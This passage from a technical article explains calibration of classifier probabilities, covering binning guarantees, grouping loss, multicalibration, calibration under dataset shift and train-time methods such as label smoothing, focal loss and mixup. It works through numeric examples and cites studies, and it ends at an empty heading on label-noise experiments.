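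Binning avoids the problem because many inputs share each output, and their average label approaches the true frequency as the amount of data grows. More generally, Gupta and colleagues showed that a guarantee whose ε shrinks to zero requires a map with at most countably many outputs. Isotonic regression also produces a limited number of values, but the analyses of it that Gupta and Ramdas mention make assumptions about the data.

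The impossibility result means that trusting a fitted temperature always depends partly on an assumption about the shape of the error. It is not evidence that temperature scaling works badly, because the fixed-label case is very unlike real data, in which frequencies usually change smoothly with the network's output.

A guarantee is expensive in data and resolution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, is the main tool in this work, according to Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*. For B bins with equal numbers of examples, it gives a conditional guarantee if

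n ≥ B × ln(2B/α) / (2ε²).

With α = 0.1, the calibration set needs roughly this many examples:

| Bins | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1,200 | 4,600 | 29,000 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 10,600 | 66,000 |
| 50 | 17,000 | 69,000 | 432,000 |

The hospital files scans with a confidence above 0.99. Even with 66,000 examples, the guarantee is only that a bin with a stated probability of 0.99 is right at least 97% of the time. With ten equal bins, the hospital can file a tenth or two tenths of its scans, but nothing in between.

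Earlier proofs were even more demanding, requiring one part of the calibration set for choosing the bin boundaries and another for measuring the frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas calculated that the earlier bound needs about 17,500 examples for ten bins with ε and α both at 0.1, although far fewer are enough in practice. They then proved guarantees for the original method, which uses all the examples for both purposes. This works because, once the boundaries are fixed at certain examples' scores, the other examples within a bin still behave like independent draws from that bin. In a test on credit defaults with 1,000 calibration examples, the gap was at most 0.05 for about 79% of predictions when the method used all the data for both purposes, and for about 63% when it split the data.

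Kumar and colleagues found a compromise that needs fewer examples. Their method fits a continuous map such as Platt scaling, sorts its outputs into bins and replaces each output by the average output in its bin. It uses labels only to fit the continuous map, which has few parameters. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed grows as B + 1/ε² instead of B/ε², so extra bins require few additional examples. With 1,000 examples from CIFAR-10, this method had a lower squared calibration error than histogram binning, especially with many bins. But its guarantee is only relative to the best map in the continuous family. The guarantee is weak if no map in the family fits the data, and Gupta and Ramdas point out that this happens for some distributions.

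Viti and Holler extended the guarantees to image segmentation, in which a network classifies every pixel, for instance as tumour or healthy tissue. Neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label, so they are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, Viti and Holler's bound accounts for how strongly each pixel influences the others and for how little labels vary where one class is much more common than the other. They obtain tight guarantees with as few as 50 calibration images because each image contributes many pixels.

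## What can the correction not repair?

Even the strongest guarantees for a calibration map apply only to averages over all inputs that receive the same probability. Suppose a two-class network gives a confidence of 0.8 to two equally large groups of scans. The network is right on 95% of the first group, which comes from a modern scanner, and on 65% of the second, which comes from an old one. Overall it is right on 80% of these scans, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is off by 15 percentage points for each group. No function of the output can correct this, because it would have to turn the same 0.8 into 0.95 for some scans and 0.65 for others.

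### Grouping loss

The harm from such differences is called the grouping loss. It is part of the refinement error, which no calibration map can remove. Let C be the accuracy among all inputs with the same stated confidence, and Q the true chance that the network is right on one particular input. With d as the divergence that belongs to the proper loss, as before, Berta and colleagues note that the refinement error has two parts:

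refinement error = E[d(C, Q)] + irreducible loss

The first part is the grouping loss. The irreducible loss remains even if every input gets its true probability. For squared error, the grouping loss is simply the variance of Q among inputs with the same confidence. In the scanner example, the expected loss breaks down as follows:

| | Squared error | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
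| Grouping loss | 0.0225 | 0.077 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.1375 | 0.423 |
| Total | 0.16 | 0.500 |

(The squared error here compares the confidence with 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, which gives half the two-class Brier score.)

Grouping loss is hard to measure because Q is unknown. Each image usually has one label, which doesn't reveal how likely the network was to be right. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates a lower bound on the loss. The method sorts predictions into bins by confidence. Within each bin, a decision tree splits the images into regions according to their features, the numbers the network computes just before its last layer. The method then measures each region's accuracy on images the tree has not seen. If a bin at 0.7 splits into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss for squared error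 is at least 0.01.

The estimate needs correcting for chance differences in accuracy and for the slight differences in confidence within each bin. It remains a lower bound because inputs within a region can still differ.

They applied this method before and after isotonic regression. The same image networks classified both ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They also tested BART, a language model, on whether a statement about a question's topic was true, using topics that were either familiar or new to the model:

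| Data and network | Calibration error | Lower bound on grouping loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.028 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| ImageNet-R, ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.017 → 0.000 | 0.036 → 0.039 |
| ImageNet-R, ViT L-16 | 0.096 → 0.000 | 0.044 → 0.043 |
| ImageNet-R, ResNet-18 | 0.057 → 0.000 | 0.010 → 0.009 |
| Familiar topics, BART | 0.026 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| New topics, BART | 0.091 → 0.000 | 0.015 → 0.015 |

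Recalibration removed the calibration error but left the grouping loss about the same. A grouping loss of 0.039 is large. Its square root is 0.20, so on a typical ImageNet-R image the recalibrated confidence of ConvNeXt Tiny is off by at least 20 percentage points. ECE would not reveal this because overconfidence and underconfidence at individual points can cancel, as Horowitz and Gal (2026) point out in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*.

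On familiar data, the estimates were close to zero for nearly every network. This is reassuring, but the estimates are lower bounds, so the tree may have missed some differences. On ImageNet-R, the regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what kind of rendition. At the same confidence, the networks were more accurate than average on sketches and less accurate on embroidery and tattoos.

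Networks with similar accuracy can differ a lot in grouping loss. ViT B-16 was right on 30.1% of ImageNet-R and ConvNeXt Tiny on 29.0%, but the estimated grouping loss was about half as large for ViT B-16. If both networks are available, this is a reason to choose between them before calibrating, since the calibration map won't remove the difference.

### Calibration within classes and subgroups

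One way to reduce grouping loss is to give the calibration map more information. Calibration within a group g means that

P(correct | confidence = p, group = g) = p, for every p.

In the scanner example, the engineer can fit one temperature for each scanner if the map also takes the scanner as an input. A two-class confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a margin of 1.39. Dividing this margin by T = 0.47 raises the confidence to 0.95 for the modern scanner, and dividing it by T = 2.24 lowers the confidence to 0.65 for the old one. Both confidences are now right, and the predicted classes do not change.

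The predicted class can also define the groups. Suppose that, among predictions made with confidence 0.8, a network is right on 90% of those for "cat" but only 70% of those for "dog". An ordinary calibration map can adjust the two differently because the predicted class is part of the network's output. Vector scaling makes this kind of correction. Grouping by the true class wouldn't work in use because the true class isn't known when the network makes a prediction.

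Fitting a separate calibration map for each group takes more labelled data. With 5,000 calibration examples, 20 equally large groups and ten confidence bins, each bin in each group holds about 25 examples. If the true accuracy in a bin is 0.8, its measured accuracy will typically be off by 0.08. Fitting a single temperature per group needs less data, but it can only correct general overconfidence or underconfidence within the group.

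Groups can also overlap. Calibration maps fitted separately to women and to people over 65 may give a 70-year-old woman different probabilities.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration handles overlapping groups with a single predictor. For a two-class problem with predicted probability f(X), it requires that for every group g in a chosen collection and every probability v,

|P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, X in g) − v| ≤ α,

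where α is a small tolerance. The paper that introduced the idea, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), proved that such a predictor exists for any collection of sufficiently large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

The original algorithm starts from an existing predictor and looks for a group and a probability level where the prediction is off by more than α. If women with a predicted risk of 0.30 turn out to be ill 35% of the time, the algorithm raises their prediction to 0.35. This may create a new error among people over 65, so the search repeats until it finds no more violations. To use the result on new patients, the software has to store the corrections. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes keeping them in a list and applying them in the original order.

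The process ends because every correction lowers the squared error. If a correction fixes a gap of δ for a share s of the population, the squared error falls by s × δ². For example, fixing a gap of 0.05 for 1% of the population lowers it by 0.000025. The squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below zero, so there can be at most 40,000 corrections that lower it by at least this much. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the expected loss never has to rise, but the predictor becomes more complex with each step.

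That argument assumes the gaps are known exactly, but the algorithm estimates them from the calibration set and can end up correcting noise. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, give the number of examples needed for a guarantee as roughly proportional to 1/α⁴, where α is the tolerance, so halving α takes about 16 times as much data.

They also ran the broadest test of whether the method helps. It covered five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, each with two classes and 10 to 20 overlapping groups. The models ranged from decision trees to fine-tuned language models with 90 million parameters. For each model, the researchers compared ordinary training with a standard correction, such as Platt scaling, isotonic regression or temperature scaling, and with a multicalibration algorithm, either the original or one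 from a newer family that in theory needs less data. They ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times and judged the results by the calibration error of the worst group.

On tabular data, multicalibration did not reduce the worst-group error of simple neural networks, which were already close to the best accuracy and worst-group error that any version reached. It could help models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, and large image and language models, for which more data was available. But the algorithms were very sensitive to their settings, and avoiding overfitting could require a large search over those settings. Platt scaling and isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well, with no settings to tune and far less computation.

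Someone with a tabular classifier should therefore check calibration within the important groups before trying multicalibration. If the errors are similar across groups, a standard correction is probably enough. Multicalibration also corrects only the groups it is given. Hansen and colleagues point out that every imperfect classifier is miscalibrated on some group, such as the inputs it misclassifies, and that correcting all such groups could require a perfect classifier.

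### Why a map can fail on new data

Dataset shift can break a calibration map that worked well on the data used to fit it. The earlier network, with a margin of 4 on every input and an accuracy of 88%, needs T = 2.01. If the hospital then buys a cheaper camera, and the margin drops to 3 and the accuracy to 60%, the old temperature gives a confidence of 0.82, which is 22 points too high. The right temperature would be 3 / ln(0.6/0.4) = 7.4. Every predicted class is the same at both temperatures.

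This can happen even if the network doesn't become worse on any kind of image. In the scanner example, suppose that a new hospital takes 90% of its scans with the old scanner. At a confidence of 0.8, the network is still right on 65% of those scans and 95% of the others, but its overall accuracy at that confidence falls to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 68%. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label for a given input does not. Covariate shift can turn grouping loss into calibration error. Without grouping loss, all inputs at 0.8 would have the same accuracy, so changing their mix would not affect calibration.

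If the shift is of this kind, the engineer doesn't need labels from the new hospital. She can weight each calibration example by how much more common such inputs are in the new setting. With weights of 0.2 for the modern scanner and 1.8 for the old one, a map fitted to the weighted data gives the correct average of 0.68. The uneven weights reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 610. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states the conditions: the chance of each label given the input must be the same in both settings, and the old data must cover the kinds of input that occur in the new one. Weighting therefore can't correct for a scanner that never appeared in the calibration set, because there are no examples to weight.

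Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. If the prevalence of a disease rises from 10% to 30%, every patient's odds of illness become 3.86 times as high. A patient whose calibrated probability was 0.20 should now get 0.49. This adjustment adds ln(3.86) = 1.35 to the log-odds, which temperature scaling cannot do, and it requires knowing or estimating the new prevalence.

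*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes several methods that combine labelled data from the old setting with unlabelled data from the new one. They depend on assumptions about what has changed, which unlabelled data alone generally can't confirm. If a new camera makes tumours look like healthy tissue, the chance of each label given the image has changed, and weighting old images won't correct the probabilities.

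### Tests of calibration under shift

According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a large 2019 study by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that post-hoc calibration fell short under distribution shift, while ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks, stayed calibrated.

A more recent test comes from satellite imagery. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took 16 image encoders, which turn images into features, and trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features for four datasets. They fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell as follows:

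| Corruption | Clean | Level 3 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Confidence did not fall nearly as fast as accuracy. The average ECE of the pretrained encoders was below 0.04 on clean images, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the encoders before any correction. Temperature scaling could not counteract this overconfidence because the temperature was fitted on clean images, where the classifiers were already well calibrated.

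Calibration on clean images did not predict which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation between ECE on clean images and ECE under level-3 cloud was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Ensembles didn't solve the problem in this test either. Each consisted of five linear classifiers on top of the same frozen encoder, so if cloud distorts the features, all five receive the same distorted features and will probably make similar predictions. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 study. A Gaussian-process classifier, which represents uncertainty about the fitted function itself, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

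Artificial corruption at these levels is extreme, and a classifier with 15% accuracy isn't much use even after temperature scaling. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied changes that occur in real use. Their eight tasks include mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from new locations, and drawings shown to networks trained on photographs. They trained 420 models with five training losses and compared ten post-hoc methods by ECE and Brier score.

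The calibration data mattered most. On all eight datasets and by both measures, the best results under dataset shift came from methods whose calibration set included some images unrelated to the task. For models trained from scratch, temperature scaling with such images was the most consistent method, and it was at least as good as a more complicated one designed for shift. After accounting for the extra images, the researchers found no significant differences between the calibration methods.

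### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures for every task, even for medical images. They added about one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images and gave each texture a label that spreads the probability evenly over the classes. They then fitted the temperature by minimizing log loss on the combined set.

It may seem strange that textures help with mammograms. For a single temperature, a small calculation shows how they could. Take 1,000 ordinary images with a margin of 4 and an accuracy of 88%, and add 100 textures that also get a margin of 4. With two classes, each texture counts as half right, so the fit aims for an accuracy of 930/1,100, or 84.5%, and the temperature rises from 2.01 to 2.35. The results depend on how accurate the network is in use:

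| Accuracy in use | Error at T = 2.01 | Error at T = 2.35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88%, as before | 0 | 3.5 points too low |
| 80% | 8 points too high | 4.5 points too high |
| 70% | 18 points too high | 14.5 points too high |

(The margin is assumed to stay at 4.)

A single temperature applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so adding textures to the calibration data lowers confidence on everything. This helps if the network would be overconfident on new data, which is common, but hurts if the data doesn't change. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several datasets, where the methods with the lowest calibration error under shift sometimes had much higher error on familiar data. The right proportion of textures therefore depends on how likely a shift is and how much harm overconfidence would do.

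The more complicated method, by Kim and Kwon, can adjust the temperature for each input. It computes the input's energy, −log Σ exp(z_k), from its logits z_k. The method lowers the temperature if the energy resembles that of correctly classified calibration images, and raises it if the energy resembles that of misclassified ones or textures. Despite this flexibility, it did not beat a single temperature fitted with the same textures.

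Ensembles need to be calibrated differently from single networks. Roschewitz and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of three networks improved calibration both on familiar data and under shift. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging worked better under shift, while fitting one temperature after averaging worked better on familiar data. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, probably because averaging already lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree and the textures lowered it too far.

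Engineers can also alter the calibration data to match the expected shift more closely. Roschewitz and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to distort the calibration images at random, which helps only as far as the distortions resemble the changes that occur in use. An engineer who expects blurred images can blur some labelled ones, but simulating a different patient population is harder.

### Temperatures from several domains

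A single temperature fitted to pooled data from several sources, or domains, can be right on average and wrong for every one of them. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 20 hospitals that share a diagnostic model, with a 21st about to join. If labelled data from several domains are available, the temperature can instead depend on the input.

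The method first fits a separate temperature on the data from each domain. It then labels every calibration input with its domain's temperature and fits a linear regression that predicts this temperature from the network's features. A new input gets the temperature that the regression predicts, so nobody has to identify its domain.

They tested the method on three collections of images. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels, which makes 76 domains including the clean images. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experiments, and GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks from different contributors. The table gives the average ECE within a domain, in per cent, for domains that the researchers did not use in calibration:

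| Dataset and network | Original | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-Base | 4.09 | 4.01 | 3.86 |
| RxRx1, ResNeXt-50 | 20.71 | 11.80 | 5.07 |
| GLDv2, ResNet-50 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

The gain was large on the cell images, where four experiments were enough to calibrate predictions on 14 others, but small for ViT-Base on ImageNet-C. The landmark results are hard to judge because some domains have only a few hundred photographs, and ECE on such small samples is high even for a calibrated classifier.

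The method should work if a new domain resembles one of the old domains or a mixture of them. Roschewitz and colleagues consider this requirement highly impractical because the engineer needs labelled data from several domains that represent the future shift. The objection is fair when all the labelled examples come from one place, but it seems too pessimistic for a network of hospitals, which may already have such data.

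### Maps that use the network's features

Other methods use the features without requiring several domains. Density-aware calibration, by Tomani and colleagues, measures how far an input is from its nearest known examples at several layers of the network. It then adjusts the temperature accordingly, so an unfamiliar input can get lower confidence even if its logits look ordinary.

In principle, this kind of map can also reduce grouping loss, because it uses the network's features as well as its output. If scans from the old scanner occupy their own region of the feature space, the map can give them lower confidence than scans from the modern one.

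*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) uses similarity in feature space to divide predictions into those that are probably correct and those that are probably wrong. It fits one isotonic regression to the first group and a modified version to the second, which pushes the probabilities towards uniform so that a person will review these cases. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this produced fewer confident errors than ordinary isotonic regression, with a competitive ECE. Deliberately flattening the probabilities flags doubtful cases, but it doesn't estimate how often they are right.

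The evidence under real shift is less encouraging. When Roschewitz and colleagues added density-aware calibration to other methods, it helped substantially on the mammograms, made some methods worse on the tissue samples, and had little effect on many of the other datasets.

Features may also change little when the inputs do. In the satellite study, corruption changed the features of encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images less than those of encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, clean and corrupted features scored about 0.82 for the satellite and aerial encoders and 0.61 for the others. But the satellite and aerial encoders lost just as much of the information needed for the task, and they became more overconfident. A map based on distance would probably treat many of these corrupted images as familiar.

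A flexible map can make confidence estimates worse than leaving them uncorrected, because it may learn a relationship that holds only in the original data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports results for a language model calibrator that used the probabilities of the generated words. It worked well on familiar data, but when it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another, it did worse than the uncorrected probabilities.

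### Labelled data from the new setting

A small labelled sample from the new setting avoids most of these assumptions. It first shows whether the old map still works. If the average confidence is 0.80 and the true accuracy is 0.68, a sample of 100 will usually reveal a problem, since the measured accuracy is typically within five points of the true value. The same examples can then be used to fit a new temperature, for which a few hundred are often enough.

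The labeled sample has to represent the inputs the network will receive. A temperature fitted only to cases that doctors found suspicious would be wrong for routine scans. The new calibration map may also become outdated if the data change again, so someone has to keep collecting labels.

Recalibrating on new data does not remove the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues fitted isotonic regressions for 27 networks on ImageNet-R, using labels from half of the dataset, and reduced the calibration error to 0.001 or less for every network. For ConvNeXt Large, the most accurate of them, the estimated grouping loss was still at least 0.060, so its recalibrated confidence was typically wrong by 24 percentage points or more on an individual image.

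## Is it better to train the network to be calibrated?

Changing the training could in principle reduce the grouping loss, which no calibration map can remove. But most train-time calibration methods are designed only to weaken or remove the reward that log loss gives for ever larger logits.

### How training can restrain confidence

Label smoothing changes the labels. With k classes and a strength of ε, the true class gets a label of 1 − ε + ε/k instead of 1, and every other class gets ε/k instead of 0. This is the same as minimising

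(1 − ε) × (ordinary log loss) + ε × (log loss against a uniform distribution).

With ten classes and ε = 0.05, the loss on a training example is lowest at a confidence of 0.955. The true class's logit then exceeds each of the others by ln(0.955/0.005) = 5.3, and a larger gap raises the loss.

A logit penalty adds the size of the logits to the loss. One common version is

log loss + α Σ_k |z_k|,

where α sets the strength. Take the earlier example with logits of 4, 2 and 1, in which the first class is the true one. With α = 0.01, doubling the logits lowers the total from 0.24 to 0.16, but tripling them raises it to 0.21. With α = 0.05, even doubling them doesn't pay.

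Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already fits well. If p_y is the probability of the true class, the loss is

−(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y.

With γ = 3, focal loss reduces an example's log loss to a thousandth of its value when p_y = 0.9 and to about a third when p_y = 0.3. Raising p_y from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore barely lowers the total loss. Focal loss is also never smaller than the log loss minus γ times the entropy of the prediction, so minimising it tends to favour higher-entropy predictions.

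Mixup changes the training data. It draws two random training examples, x_i and x_j, with labels q_i and q_j, and blends both the inputs and the labels:

x̃ = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j

q̃ = λ q_i + (1 − λ) q_j

The proportion λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If each pixel is a blend of 70% cat picture and 30% dog picture, the label is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". To fit such labels, the network has to change its probabilities gradually between one training example and another.

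As Horowitz and Gal point out, neither label smoothing nor focal loss is a proper loss. Suppose there are two classes and the true chance of the first is 0.8. The expected loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.77 for label smoothing with ε = 0.1, and at about 0.59 for focal loss with γ = 3. Both losses therefore encourage underconfidence, which offsets the overconfidence that comes from overfitting, but the two cancel only if the value of ε or γ suits the dataset.

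### What the training methods cost

Unlike temperature scaling, a training method requires a new training run, and usually several, because the engineer has to find the right strength. Wang and colleagues tried five strengths each for label smoothing, a logit penalty and focal loss. The best label smoothing strength, ε, was 0.01 on house numbers and 0.09 on CIFAR-100, and a small change could raise ECE a lot. When they varied the CIFAR-10 training set from 3,000 to 40,000 images, the best strengths fell as accuracy rose. A strength tuned on one dataset may therefore not suit another.

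Train-time calibration does not need a separate calibration set, which helps where labels are scarce. This advantage holds only if the method works well enough when the engineer guesses how strongly to apply it. Tuning that strength takes held-out labelled data, which the engineer could use to fit a temperature instead.

Some methods also make each training run longer. Ordinary mixup adds little time, since blending two images takes little computation. A more elaborate version from 2025, described below, trains the network on hundreds of thousands of artificial images in addition to the originals.

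A training method can also raise or lower accuracy. Losing accuracy to get better confidence is hard to justify if adjusting one number after training could have corrected the confidence. A gain in accuracy would be a reason to use the method even if it didn't improve confidence.

### Restrained networks after temperature scaling

Train-time methods usually look good next to an uncorrected network. The more useful comparison gives both networks a post-hoc correction, and Wang and colleagues ran it on four datasets. They trained 32-layer residual networks on three sets of images and a smaller convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups. The table gives ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs:

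| Dataset | Standard training | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

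Before correction, standard training had the highest ECE in every row. After temperature scaling, it had the lowest ECE on all three image datasets, although its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was only 0.02 points, too small to matter. On 20 Newsgroups, the logit penalty did better, with 2.71% against 3.11% for standard training. When histogram binning replaced temperature scaling, standard training had the lowest ECE on all four datasets, with 2.52% against 2.61% for the penalty on 20 Newsgroups. Repeating the CIFAR tests with a 110-layer network gave similar results.

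The fitted temperatures show why the restrained networks gained so little. On CIFAR-10, the temperature was 2.51 after standard training and 0.96 after label smoothing. The smoothed network's average confidence was already about right, so no single temperature could fix its remaining error. In particular, it was still overconfident on the inputs it was least sure about.

The training methods also affected accuracy, given here in per cent:

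| Dataset | Standard training | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 95.0 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.6 | 63.7 | 63.1 | 60.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 72.9 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 59.2 |

Label smoothing and the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. Focal loss reduced it by four points on CIFAR-100 and by almost 14 on 20 Newsgroups. On 20 Newsgroups, focal loss also had the lowest ECE before correction, so choosing a network by uncorrected ECE would have meant picking the least accurate one.

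A weakness of this experiment is that Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each training method by its ECE on the test set, before any correction. This makes the training methods look better than they should before correction. It could make them look worse after correction, because the strength that works best alone may be too strong for a network that will also get a temperature. Wang and colleagues partly address this for label smoothing. They computed the ECE at the best possible temperature for several values of ε, and more smoothing made it worse. Weaker smoothing would thus have brought label smoothing closer to standard training, but probably not made it better than standard training.

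The other weakness is that they report only ECE and accuracy. Without log loss or Brier scores, it is hard to tell how much information the restrained networks lost.

### Do restrained networks lose track of difficulty?

Wang and colleagues think that networks trained with label smoothing or a logit penalty lose information about which examples are hard. Networks tend to learn easy examples early in training and hard ones late. For each training example, they recorded the epoch from which the network classified it correctly through the end of training. They then compared the largest logits of examples learned early and late. After standard training, the logits covered a wide range, and early and late examples differed visibly. After label smoothing or the logit penalty, nearly all the logits fell into a narrow band, with little difference between early and late examples.

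This is what we would expect from the formula for label smoothing, which sets the same target for every training example, 0.955 in the case above, however easy or hard. If the network reaches that target on every example, its confidence no longer reflects how difficult each one is.

A made-up case shows what this could cost. There are two classes. The network is right on 98% of the easy half of the inputs and on 70% of the hard half. Standard training doubles the true log-odds, which gives confidences of 0.9996 and 0.845. A restrained network with the same accuracy gives 0.84 to everything:

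| Network | ECE before | Log loss before | ECE after | Log loss after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.417 | 0 | 0.354 |
| Restrained | 0 | 0.440 | 0 | 0.440 |

The restrained network has a perfect ECE from the start and can't improve. Setting T = 2 gives the standard network exactly the right probability for each half. Even before this correction, the restrained network has a higher loss than the standard one, a difference that ECE does not measure.

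Real networks are less extreme than this, and the evidence for the explanation is indirect. The logit comparison uses training examples, but the network needs to tell easy inputs from hard ones in new data. Wang and colleagues did find that, with label smoothing, the ECE at the best possible temperature starts to rise partway through training. On CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups, the rise came when they cut the learning rate. They conjecture that it happens because the network begins to fit the hard examples while the smoothing holds down its confidence on the easy ones.

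### When classes overlap

The strongest argument for training the network to be calibrated is a theorem in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023). It shows that temperature scaling cannot calibrate some networks, even when the temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities, so a larger calibration set wouldn't help.

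In their simplest example, each input is a single number. The inputs of class A are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and those of class B over an equally long interval that starts a little further to the right. Where the intervals overlap, A and B each have a true probability of 0.5. There are k classes, arranged in such pairs, and the pairs are far apart.

A large network trained until it makes no training errors fits every label in the region where classes A and B overlap, even though each label there is equally likely to be A or B. Near a training example labelled A, the network is very confident in A, and its logit for B is no higher than its logits for the other classes, which are impossible at that point. Raising the temperature takes probability away from A but spreads it evenly over B and the impossible classes.

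The damage is easy to calculate if the intervals of A and B coincide and all the logits except the largest are equal. The best temperature then gives A a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among k − 1 classes. With ten classes, B gets 0.056 when it should get 0.5. The log loss is ln 2 + ½ ln(k − 1):

| Classes | True probabilities | Best temperature | Equal probability for every class |
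| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 2.99 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 4.15 | 6.91 |

The theorem generalizes the middle column. It gives a lower bound on the calibration error, and this bound grows with the amount of overlap and the logarithm of the number of classes. The error of random guessing grows equally fast, so Chidambaram and Ge describe the scaled network as asymptotically no better than random. In the table, the scaled network is clearly better than random at every size. The two results are compatible because rates of growth don't depend on constant factors such as the ½.

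They then prove that a form of mixup avoids the problem. Any point in the overlap lies between many training examples of A and many of B. Mixup blends these examples and produces new ones at that point, whose labels together give both classes a substantial share. A network that fits these labels therefore gives neither class a probability near zero, and its error stays below a constant regardless of the number of classes.

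### How far the theorem reaches

The negative result depends on three assumptions about the network. On every training example, the logit of the given label must exceed every other logit by more than log k. The other logits must lie within a fixed distance of one another. The label's logit must also hardly change within a small neighbourhood of a good share of the training examples. The data can have any number of dimensions, but the classes must be about equally common and many of them must overlap with a few others.

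Chidambaram and Ge checked the first assumption on ResNeXt-50 networks. On CIFAR-10, the largest logit averaged 14.6 and the second largest 0.4, a gap far above log 10 ≈ 2.3. The gap barely changed when they sampled points around the training images. But they didn't test whether the remaining logits are close together, which the argument also requires. If a network shown a husky gives "wolf" a much higher logit than "banana", a higher temperature moves probability mostly to "wolf", as it should.

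For data with d dimensions, the positive result needs a version of mixup that blends d + 1 examples at once. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so each blend would combine 3,073 images. The proof also assumes that the non-overlapping classes are well separated and that the blends cover nearly all of the data. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that blending two images is enough for real neural networks.

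The result also concerns the calibration of the whole probability vector. In the example, the best temperature gives the predicted class a confidence of 0.5, and the prediction is right half the time, so a hospital that only compares the confidence with a threshold would find nothing wrong.

A richer map of the outputs could avoid the theorem's limit, at least in this example. When the network predicts A, the only other possible class is B. Matrix scaling can use this by adding each class's logit to its partner's, which gives A and B probabilities of almost exactly 0.5 each and lowers the log loss to 0.69. If the intervals overlap only partly, the same kind of map gives B a probability equal to its average frequency among inputs predicted as A. The error then stays below a constant for any number of classes, as it does with mixup. Vector scaling would not help, because it cannot make the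 corrected logit of B depend on the logit of A.

Fitting the map still requires identifying which classes are partners. A full matrix for 1,000 classes has too many entries to fit freely, but in the example, counting labels would be enough to identify them. With 25,000 calibration images, the network would predict each class for about 25, and about half of those would carry the partner's label. The theorem is therefore an argument against correcting with a single temperature, and a much weaker one against post-hoc calibration in general.

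### The label-noise experiments

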